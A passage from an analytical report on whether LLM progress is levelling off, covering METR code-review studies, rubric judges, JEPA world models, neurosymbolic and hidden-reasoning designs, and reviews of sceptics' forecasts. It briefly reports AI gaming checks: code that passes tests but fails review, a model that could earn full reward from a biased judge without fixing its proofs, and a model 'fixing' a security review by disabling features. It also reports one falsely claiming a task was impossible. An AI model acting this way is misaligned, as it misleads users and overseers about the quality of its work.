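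Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew the opposite lesson. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes making AI better at building AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works.

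Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that tests matter but disagree about how much important work can be tested and how far progress on it would carry over to the rest. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) considers it possible that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

If Marcus is right, the cause is the lack of a good reward, which is a problem with the training objective and data, not the transformer. A different architecture trained the same way would have the same trouble. Without a check, models are also harder to train for such work, and customers have no easy way to catch the models' mistakes.

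### Code that passes its tests

Programming lets researchers measure the difference between the two kinds of judgement, because a program can test whether code works but not whether it is good enough for others to maintain. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the tests the projects' programmers had written. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could have used without changes.

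All four pieces of code had too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do such tasks from scratch. Code that isn't ready to use can therefore still save time, if finding its faults doesn't take too long.

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes by five models, mixed with changes by human programmers. The reviewers did not know which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and a program tests the fixes.

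The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had adopted all of them years before. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

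METR doesn't regard this as proof of a fixed limit. The agents had one try each, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the work, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Newer models also had different faults from older ones. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in the quality of its code.

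### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has published figures on how well agents do its own staff's work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Task | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
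| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | – | 25% (August to October) |

The rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. But staff may have started giving the agents easier or harder tasks, so the figures could overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

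The difference between 79% and 25% doesn't fit a simple division between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Code that serves models is fairly easy to test, because a program can check its speed and output. Spotting trouble in a training run takes some judgement. The coding tasks may be longer or harder, which would matter more than how easily someone can check them.

Choosing what to study is probably the hardest work to check. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

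### Rubrics and model judges

Rewards can also come from people, as they did for Cursor's Composer. Another way to train a model on work that needs judgement is to have an expert write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

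Suppose a letter refusing an insurance claim should cite the right clause (weight 5), explain why it applies (3) and tell the customer how to appeal (2). A letter that does everything except explain why the clause applies earns 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. The expert writes the rubric once, and the judge can then apply it cheaply to thousands of attempts.

Training can work with an imperfect judge if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge that picks the better of two letters 70% of the time is right 40 percentage points more often than it is wrong. Training will still move in the right direction, but it will need about six times as many comparisons (1/0.4²) as it would with a perfect judge. Consistent mistakes are much worse. If the judge prefers confident letters, training will make the letters more confident whether or not they are correct, and adding comparisons will strengthen the effect.

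Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's study shows how such a bias could arise. They built a tool that searched proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and then asked a small LLM whether each one hid an unsupported claim. All five claims it flagged were real faults, but it caught only four of the eight bad proofs. The other four contained no such phrases. In one, the model had applied a real theorem to a case that the theorem doesn't cover. If a developer used this tool as a reward, a model could get the full reward by leaving out the phrases without fixing the gaps in its proofs.

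A better judge would close some of these loopholes, so METR's *Research Update* treats the quality of LLM judges as an important question. If LLM judges can give useful rewards for messier work, the difference between test scores and human reviews is less likely to be a lasting barrier. The scores on philosophical arguments suggest that models do not yet judge some subjects well enough to replace people.

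### A boundary or a lag

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Benjamin Todd, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, thinks people who make such arguments mistake AI's weaker performance on open-ended tasks for slower improvement. Todd (2026) estimates in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is harder to check, compared with work that is easier to check.

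Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that no program can check, but take longer. He also thinks that skills from mathematics and code carry over to other work, though he allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Averaging many judgments reduces random mistakes, which supports his first argument, but it does not remove mistakes that judges make consistently.

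The best direct evidence on rates of improvement comes from METR's maintainers, and it is weak. Models' scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

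Even a clear difference in percentage points would not settle the question, because the difference can grow or shrink while the time lag stays the same. Suppose test scores over five years are 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99%, and maintainers' scores follow exactly one year behind. The difference grows from 9 points in the second year to 40 in the third and fourth, then falls to 9 in the fifth.

A better measure is the delay, in months, between the test score reaching a given level and the maintainers' score reaching the same level. If that delay stays the same or gets shorter, the gap is a lag. If the maintainers' score levels off while the test score keeps rising, the models have reached a limit, at least with that way of training. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and pay experts to review the results without knowing which model produced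 them.

A developer could separately test whether skills carry over by training one copy of a model further on mathematics and code alone, then asking lawyers, doctors and editors to compare its work with the original's. If they preferred the new version's work, Yudkowsky's phrase "anything you can definitely test" would understate how far the methods reach. If they saw no difference, each field would need good rewards of its own, and progress there would depend on how quickly its experts could write them.

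## Proposed replacements for the current paradigm

Many people who expect a plateau think better rewards won't be enough and the system itself has to change. Some want models that predict what will happen in the world instead of what someone would write. Others would combine neural networks with conventional logic, let models reason without writing one token after another, or use networks that update their own weights, such as Titans. If LLM developers can adopt one of these ideas, it will extend the current paradigm rather than replace it.

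### World models that predict abstract summaries

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), LeCun says a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". An LLM is trained on many accounts of people dropping glasses, but LeCun wants a model that can predict what will happen to a particular glass if a robot's hand opens, and use that prediction to choose the next movement.

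His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained one on more than a million hours of video, in three repeated steps:

1. A network called the encoder turns a video clip with some patches missing into representations, which are lists of numbers that summarise what the clip shows.
2. A second network, the predictor, uses these to predict the representations of the missing patches.
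3. Training compares the predictions with the representations that a slowly changing copy of the encoder gives for the complete clip, then adjusts both networks.

A model that had to predict every pixel would waste resources on details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, which a JEPA can leave out of its representations. But if the encoder gave every clip the same representation, prediction would be perfect but useless. This failure is called collapse, and the slowly changing copy helps prevent it.

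Both networks are transformers, so JEPA changes the training objective and keeps the architecture.

Watching videos doesn't teach a model what a robot's own movements will do, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm. It learned to predict the representation of the next frame from the representation of the current frame and the arm's movement.

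The system plans from a picture of the goal. It tries 800 random movements in simulation and measures how far each predicted result is from the goal by adding up the differences between the lists of numbers that represent them. It then tries another 800 movements similar to the best ones. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, and the process starts again with a new camera image.

The researchers compared this system with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating people. Each figure comes from ten attempts in each of two labs that neither model had seen.

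| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Each movement took 16 seconds to plan. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning took four minutes per movement, even though Cosmos tried only a tenth as many options. The robot never completed the pick-and-place task using Cosmos.

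For that task, the researchers supplied V-JEPA 2 with two pictures of intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

LeCun objected that small errors in LLMs build up as the text gets longer. Assran and colleagues report the same problem when predicting frames, since each predicted frame becomes the input for the next prediction. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices per movement, there are 1,000 plans of three movements and ten billion plans of ten movements.

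### What happens when JEPA gets bigger

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with eight billion weights, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that its prediction error *L* depends on training compute *C* according to

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

Like the Chinchilla law for LLMs, the formula has a floor *E*, but its exponent changes as compute grows. When fitted to models with up to two billion weights, it accurately predicted the errors of models two and four times as large.

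Models learned simpler skills first. They could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ training operations, but could push an object towards a target only after about 10²², a hundred times as many.

On a real robot, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials, which involve picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. The pick-and-place figure is hard to compare with V-JEPA 2's 80% and 65% because the model was given only one picture of the final goal. π0.5, a rival model that takes written instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasping trials and 0% of lifting trials. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5's training data contained too few examples of the word "lift".

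The formula also suggests that RoboJEPA is close to its floor, so more compute would help little without more data or a better method. Training the models on longer chains of their own predictions lowered that floor, which shows that a floor fitted to one training method need not apply to another. Reasoning models learned to recover from their mistakes in a similar way.

Other recent results are better but narrower. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system that scores each possible movement directly, without simulating the future. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 85 of 100 trials with a picture of the goal, and 94 with typed instructions. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) raised the success rate on long tasks to 46.2%, from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs.

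None of these systems can do nearly as wide a range of work as an LLM. AMI Labs has not announced a product, and its vice-president Michael Rabbat said the company is in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026, summarising a TechCrunch report).

LLM developers can also use JEPA's strengths. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to an LLM, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. An LLM could also call the planner as it would a calculator.

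### World Labs and generated scenes

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded World Labs in San Francisco, uses "world model" quite differently from LeCun. Her company's model produces pixels, which LeCun wants to avoid. ABC News quotes her calling "world model" "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI".

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer pretrained on text, images, video and 3D data. The model takes pictures of a place, each tagged with its position, and generates what a camera would see from another position. It can produce up to a minute of video, and film-makers, game designers and roboticists might use such scenes. World Labs compares Atlas to an LLM because both generate what comes next from a context. Developers of LLMs that already handle images would not have to change much to build a similar model.

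Atlas also generates false details. In one example, it turned a ground-level photo of a garden into an aerial view with an imaginary cottage and house next to the garden. Given two more photos, it showed the real buildings. Invented details are useful in a film but dangerous when a robot relies on them to avoid walls. Models that predict images share this problem with models that predict text, because neither can recover a fact missing from both the training data and the input.

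### Why JEPA struggles with text

A JEPA predicts a single representation, which works best when there is roughly one right answer. Suppose the word after "For lunch I had" is equally likely to be "soup" or "salad", and the encoder represents them as 0 and 10. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 5, which represents neither word. An LLM avoids this problem by giving each word a probability of 50%.

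The encoder could also lower the error by moving the two words closer together, for example to 4 and 6. If it moves them close enough, the model can no longer tell them apart, which is called collapse. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, found this pattern when they trained one JEPA on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 sentences. The image model kept learning useful distinctions, but the text model's representations became more and more alike, and this happened on five different samples of sentences. The models were small, and a version that predicts several possible answers might avoid the problem.

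*LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) keeps next-token prediction and adds a JEPA objective. The model sees two versions of the same information, such as a description of a program and its code, and learns to predict the representation of one from the other. In one small pretraining test, accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.6%. But the method took three times as much training compute, so it is worthwhile only if ordinary training with the same compute would have achieved less. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method also needs paired data.

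*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) improved the results by reusing stored training pairs, but again only in small experiments. For text, then, JEPA has so far been an addition to LLMs.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. They are designed to prevent errors in exact reasoning, such as an illegal move in a puzzle or a decision that breaks a company's policy.

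Suppose a customer's insurance began on 1 March and a pipe burst on 27 February. An LLM reads the customer's letter and fills in the two dates, and an ordinary program then applies the rule that damage before the start date isn't covered. The program will always compare the dates correctly, but if the LLM fills in the date of the letter by mistake, the program will apply the rule to a wrong date.

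Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe several other ways to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Developers can penalise a network during training for breaking a rule, but Belle and Marcus warn that it may still break the rule afterwards. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a language model and a symbolic deduction engine work together to find proofs, while the company's AlphaProof pairs a language model with Lean. Belle and Marcus consider the neurosymbolic approach promising and perhaps the only way to make AI reliable, but they don't think it is enough by itself.

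Critics can reply that LLM developers adopted this idea long ago. Belle and Marcus themselves describe the code interpreters in LLM products as a neurosymbolic approach, though in a footnote they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in quite the same way as a logic solver. If it does, nearly every programming agent is neurosymbolic. Marcus would then have been right about what LLMs needed, but since they now have it, his argument would give no reason to expect applications to plateau.

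A stricter definition might require the symbolic part to control the system or be built into the network, so that the LLM can't bypass it. Most agents wouldn't meet that definition, and their successes would then be evidence that the stricter kind of integration isn't necessary.

Belle and Marcus's further claim that logical reasoning makes a separate solver "unavoidable" is too strong for problems of moderate size. In Utsho and colleagues' puzzle tests, GPT-5 Pro solved every level of the satisfiability problems, a standard job for logic solvers, without tools. For larger problems, a solver is more reliable and needs less computation. The weak point is the LLM's translation of a problem into a form that software can handle, and the tests of this that Belle and Marcus cite date from 2023.

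### Text diffusion and hidden reasoning

An ordinary LLM writes its answer in order, so if the first words commit it to a bad answer, it can only correct the error later in the text. Text diffusion is meant to remove this restriction. The model starts with every token of the answer hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, then predicts the rest again using the tokens on both sides. In "the dog barked", for example, it might fill in "barked" before "dog".

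Diffusion can also be faster, because the model writes several tokens in each run. But these models usually learn from the same text as other LLMs, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Developers can combine the approaches. *DLLM-JEPA* adds a JEPA objective to text diffusion, which raises the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 1.8 percentage points.

Reasoning in hidden states is a more direct response to the limits of a chain of thought. Each time a model writes a token, it reduces thousands of internal numbers to one choice from its vocabulary. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each one can carry at most about 17 bits of information. A model that reasons in hidden states skips the token and feeds its internal numbers back into the first layer.

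In 2024 researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego compared the two methods in an experiment called Coconut, using GPT-2, a very small LLM from 2019.

| Test | Written chain of thought | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 34.1% |
| Logic problems that require planning (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% |

A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, which helps when a model must search for the right path. Written steps worked better for arithmetic. These results came from a very small model, so they are weak evidence of whether either advantage would hold at the size of GPT-6.2 Astra.

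This design doesn't require developers to start again either. The network in *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) first learns to predict the next token like any other LLM. Further training teaches it to reason in hidden states, and a separate network turns the result into text. The main drawback is that people can't read the hidden steps, so it's harder to tell where a model went wrong or whether it cheated.

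### Whether LLMs can handle the physical world

After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*). Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar point in June, telling the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. He thinks the geometry, movement and contact involved are much more complex than predicting the next word.

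Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of over 270 million miles. They still make strange mistakes. California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

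Waymo's record shows that a machine can do a difficult physical job without a new paradigm. It doesn't refute LeCun's point about LLMs, though, because Waymo's cars run on a system built specifically for driving.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) is closer to an LLM. Google made earlier models in this series by further training a version of Gemini on robot actions. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the new models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is impressive for a humanoid, but on a line that handles 1,000 parts an hour, the robot would fail on about 40 of them.

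GPT-6.2 Astra is the most direct test of whether LLMs can handle physical tasks, since it is a general-purpose LLM. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it control of a simulated humanoid on ten tasks, and it succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That success rate is too low for work around fragile objects, and real objects are harder to handle than simulated ones. But the score would have been close to zero if models like this could not handle physical tasks at all.

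These results refute the broad claim that a system descended from LLMs can't act in the physical world. They don't show that training on text alone is enough, because GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini models also learned from images. To test whether text is enough, a developer would have to train two models that are identical except that one learns from no images or video, and then have both control the same robot.

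LeCun has a better argument about how much practice a machine needs. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven millions of miles. V-JEPA 2 offers some support for his approach because it needed less than 62 hours of robot footage to learn to pick up cups in unfamiliar labs. But it had already been trained on a million hours of video, which would take a person about 114 years to watch.

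### When a new paradigm might arrive

Even if LLMs level off, the plateau could be short. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new paradigm.

Suppose a paradigm has lasted *T* years, and today is equally likely to be any point in its lifetime. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm will end within *t* more years if that share is greater than *T*/(*T* + *t*), and the probability of this is

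1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*) = *t*/(*T* + *t*)

Setting this equal to one quarter gives *t* = *T*/3. The table applies the formula to four milestones on Alexander's list, as of 2026.

| Last advance of the same size | Age in years | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
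| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

LeCun would keep deep learning but replace the LLM, which suggests using the transformer's row. If AI instead needs an idea as fundamental as the multi-layer network, the chance of finding it doesn't reach 25% until about 2046. The formula can't be used to determine how big the missing idea is.

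There are also very few cases to check the formula against. Alexander lists six milestones, with gaps of two to 43 years. In 1983, 16 years after multi-layer networks, the formula would have given an even chance of the next advance by 1999, but deep learning took until 2010. In 2015, five years after deep learning, it would have given an even chance by 2020, and the transformer arrived in 2017. One forecast was too early and the other too late, as we would expect from a reasonable formula, but also from many bad ones.

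People choose such milestones in hindsight. The transformer began as a design for machine translation, and few people in 2017 would have listed it alongside deep learning. The next paradigm may already exist unrecognized, perhaps as one of the designs above.

Alexander considers the objection that later discoveries are harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. He answers that the number of researchers also grows, which has kept the gaps between discoveries roughly constant, and that AI can now help with the search. He therefore treats the formula's waiting times as upper bounds. That isn't justified, because he also argues that leading developers won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he is right, the success of LLMs could delay their replacement.

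A new idea also needs time to become useful. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks a successor would take less time, since most of those years went into scaling up and developers now have enormous computing power. This is plausible for a system that learns from text or video, but less so for robots. RoboJEPA's largest training run used about a third as much compute as GPT-3's in 2020, yet it was close to the limit of what it could learn from its data, so a company with far more chips would still have to collect more data.

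The formula gives the chance of an equally large invention, but that invention might not fix a particular error. A new network trained on the same text would still have to guess birthdays it had never seen, and an agent built on that network would still have to decide which emails to trust.

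## Whether useful applications have levelled off

We can check whether useful applications of LLMs have already begun to plateau, because several people who expected this published forecasts specific enough to compare with events up to December 2026.

### Thane Ruthenis's bear case

*A Bear Case*, from March 2025, is the most detailed of these forecasts. Ruthenis expected LLMs to keep improving, but in ways that mattered less and less. On this view, LLMs can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, and close variations of those problems, but very little else. They seem more capable because people do part of the work. For example, someone who brainstorms with a chatbot may pick out the one good idea in ten and credit the chatbot for it.

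| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-6 and their rivals bring only minor improvements | Failed | The best score on a test of paid freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year |
| Agents lose track of complex tasks almost as badly as in the days of GPT-3.5 | Failed | METR's time horizon grew about 27-fold in 20 months |
| Reports of discoveries by AI turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Failed | Computers have checked the proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis |
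| Reinforcement learning helps little with work that is hard to check | Undecided | Models do much better on such work, but the cause is unclear |
| LLMs fail when they leave familiar tasks | Undecided | Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are high, but wider training could explain them |
| LLMs stay tools into the 2030s | Undecided | Agents finish some whole projects alone, but people direct most work |
| LLMs do not set off runaway self-improvement | Holding | People still set the research priorities at OpenAI |

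The first verdict needs a qualification, because the claim that pretraining GPT-6 would achieve little is still untested. Ruthenis pictured GPT-6 as a model trained with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. The largest models of late 2025 used only 10 to 25 times as much, according to one estimate in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*. But Ruthenis was wrong to expect that no other known method would make up for weak gains from pretraining.

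Ruthenis made an exception for mathematics. If LLMs solved it, the consequences would be hard to estimate and the other predictions might fail. OpenAI's model made progress on only about 9% of the problems it tried, so LLMs have not solved mathematics in the sense of answering every question. But Ruthenis doubted that they would bring major advances even in fields where results are easy to check. The exception therefore applies at least in part, and the undecided claims are less likely to hold than they seemed in 2025.

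In a September 2025 comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that LLMs would not become AGI, after using o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Ruthenis still gave LLMs a chance of about 20% of transforming the world, which might happen within the decade if METR's trend continued to tasks longer than a month. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027.

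Ruthenis added that even an LLM powerful enough to wipe out humanity would not be a general intelligence, because it would only approximate one, like an enormous flowchart. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the system works inside, not about what people could use it for. A firm would pay for a system that did its accounts correctly even if it worked like a flowchart.

The view that LLMs are competent only near their training data came partly from another forecaster, Cole Wyeth. Wyeth later admitted underestimating how far reasoning models could improve, and lost a bet on AI progress after the results for Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

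### Taylor Lunt's predictions for 2027

The predictions in *My AI Predictions for 2027* run to the end of that year, so most verdicts on them are provisional. Lunt, a programmer, divides thinking into shallow and deep. Shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step reasoning, including long calculations. In deep thinking, the unconscious mind makes new connections, which produce good jokes, business ideas and scientific discoveries. Lunt believes that LLMs have become much better at shallow thinking but hardly any better at deep thinking.

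Part of the argument depends on the fixed number of layers, which is 96 in GPT-3. Lunt's example of a task that needs more steps than that is the Collatz problem, in which you halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until you reach 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. A model can write the steps down, but Lunt compares this to having to stop every ten seconds, write one word and forget everything else. The comparison exaggerates how much is lost, because a transformer can reuse many of its earlier calculations.

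| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs make no important discoveries except by accident | Failed | New proofs in mathematics |
| Agents stay on task much longer and beat many games they have not played before | Holding | METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Undecided | Early experiments support it, but later reports do not |
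| Most people agree that LLMs are levelling off | Undecided | Not true so far |
| LLMs still make mistakes that a five-year-old would not | Holding | Occasional absurd errors by leading models |
| Humanoid robots are useful only in demonstrations | Holding | Gemini's work on car production lines was a proof of concept |

Lunt might dispute the first verdict, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in January 2026 Lunt would credit AI only with discoveries it made by itself. But OpenAI's model worked on most of its problems from a single prompt. These results seriously challenge the idea that LLMs can't think deeply, unless finding a new proof counts as shallow thinking. If it does, the distinction between deep and shallow thinking is much less useful for judging which jobs LLMs can do.

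Lunt also reported in January that an LLM still made a very elementary mistake about once a day. When Lunt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a new icon's lines as thick as those of the icon it replaced, Claude said this was impossible and suggested changing the old icon to match the new one. Newer models can make mistakes that are just as elementary. In October 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a game developer who had asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, which it did by turning off the insecure features.

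### Stuart Armstrong's signs of a bubble

Around the end of 2025, Armstrong listed reasons to think investors had overestimated LLMs. Businesses had earned little from them, AI companies were losing money, and there had been no mass unemployment, no flood of new software and no sudden economic growth. Models still hallucinated, and some experts and stock market analysts had lost confidence. Armstrong made an exception for programming, where LLMs were clearly improving.

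The claims about employment, economic growth and hallucination still hold. It is still unclear whether businesses earn a good return and whether there is now a flood of new software. The market evidence is also mixed. Reuters reported a sharp fall in AI shares in November 2026, but the Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share offering that month was the largest on record.

Armstrong would have expected spending on computing to fall as models became more efficient if LLMs were leading to AGI. This doesn't follow, because when a model becomes cheaper to run, customers can use it for jobs that were not worth the price before, so total spending may rise.

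A bubble is different from a plateau. Armstrong accepts that LLMs could transform the economy even if their developers fail to earn back what they spent. Free models are only months behind the best ones, so a competitor can offer something similar at a low price, and customers would then get most of the benefit. Railways and the internet both kept spreading after their bubbles burst.

In the discussion of the essay, Armstrong gave perhaps a 20% chance that more computing power would keep bringing major improvements. So Armstrong and Ruthenis both thought a plateau likely but far from certain, and one failed forecast from each would not show careless reasoning.

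Some sceptical forecasts are also too easy to be informative. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 most confident predictions for 2025 as correct. He then predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. That prediction could easily be correct even if the number of useful applications doubled every few months.

### Forecasts that were too low or too high

Ajeya Cotra expected rapid progress in 2026 but still found parts of her forecast too cautious. In January she guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. She started from five hours and assumed roughly two doublings a year, the average since 2019. At the 2025 rate, the time horizon would have reached 54 hours.

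By March, Cotra considered her guess much too low. METR's tests then included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once in six tries, and four of them every time. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The new tasks are harder, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her original guess looks closer than her revised one.

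She also made ten predictions about specific achievements, and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five of them an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so she expected about five to come true. By mid-August three of the easier five had happened or probably had:

- An AI had finished a Pokémon game about as fast as a ten-year-old might.
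- AI systems had solved the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.
- An AI could probably make a simple visual novel, a kind of story game, from one paragraph of instructions.

She counted one of the five harder tasks, research good enough for a top mathematics journal, as achieved in spirit. Overall, she judged that achievements were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

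Other forecasters expected too much. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In September Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was writing about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that went into finished products. He thought Amodei had misjudged the speed of adoption more than the quality of the tools.

### Paid freelance work

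*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests useful applications better than most benchmarks because it uses jobs that somebody paid for. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The average project took a person about 29 hours and cost about $630, though half cost $200 or less.

An agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces the finished work. Human reviewers compare this work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project either passes or fails, so an agent that does 95% of the work well but leaves out a required file gets no credit.

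In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

We can use the insurer's arithmetic to estimate when a customer should try the agent first. Suppose running the agent costs $20, having someone review the result costs $60, and a failed project goes to a freelancer at full price. Trying the agent first saves money on average if its chance of success is higher than $80 divided by the freelancer's price.

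| Success rate | Average gain on a $630 project | Average gain on a $200 project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$64 | −$75 |
| 21% | $52 | −$38 |
| 41.3% | $180 | $3 |

At these costs, using the best agent of 2025 would have lost money on both projects. Using Fable would save a lot on the expensive one and just break even on the cheap one. Agents are therefore worth using for a wider range of work than before, even though Fable still fails most of the time.

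Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the 2025 agents' failures by type, with some failures counted under more than one. About 46% of the failed results were of poor quality and 36% were incomplete (for example, a video much shorter than the client had asked for). About 18% included damaged or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent (for example, a building that changed shape from one picture to the next). An agent can learn to catch many of these faults by opening its files and comparing them with the instructions. Poor quality is harder to fix because the agent has to recognise what a professional would do better.

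Fable's overall score doesn't show which of these faults remain or how serious they are. A slightly dull logo and an empty file both count as failures, though a client could use the logo after a few changes.

The index leaves out work that requires talking with the client or working in a team. Developers may also have trained their newer models on projects similar to those in the index. Such training would still make the models more useful for that kind of work, so the gain is evidence against a plateau in applications, even if it does not reflect an improvement in general ability.

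### Code that maintainers would accept

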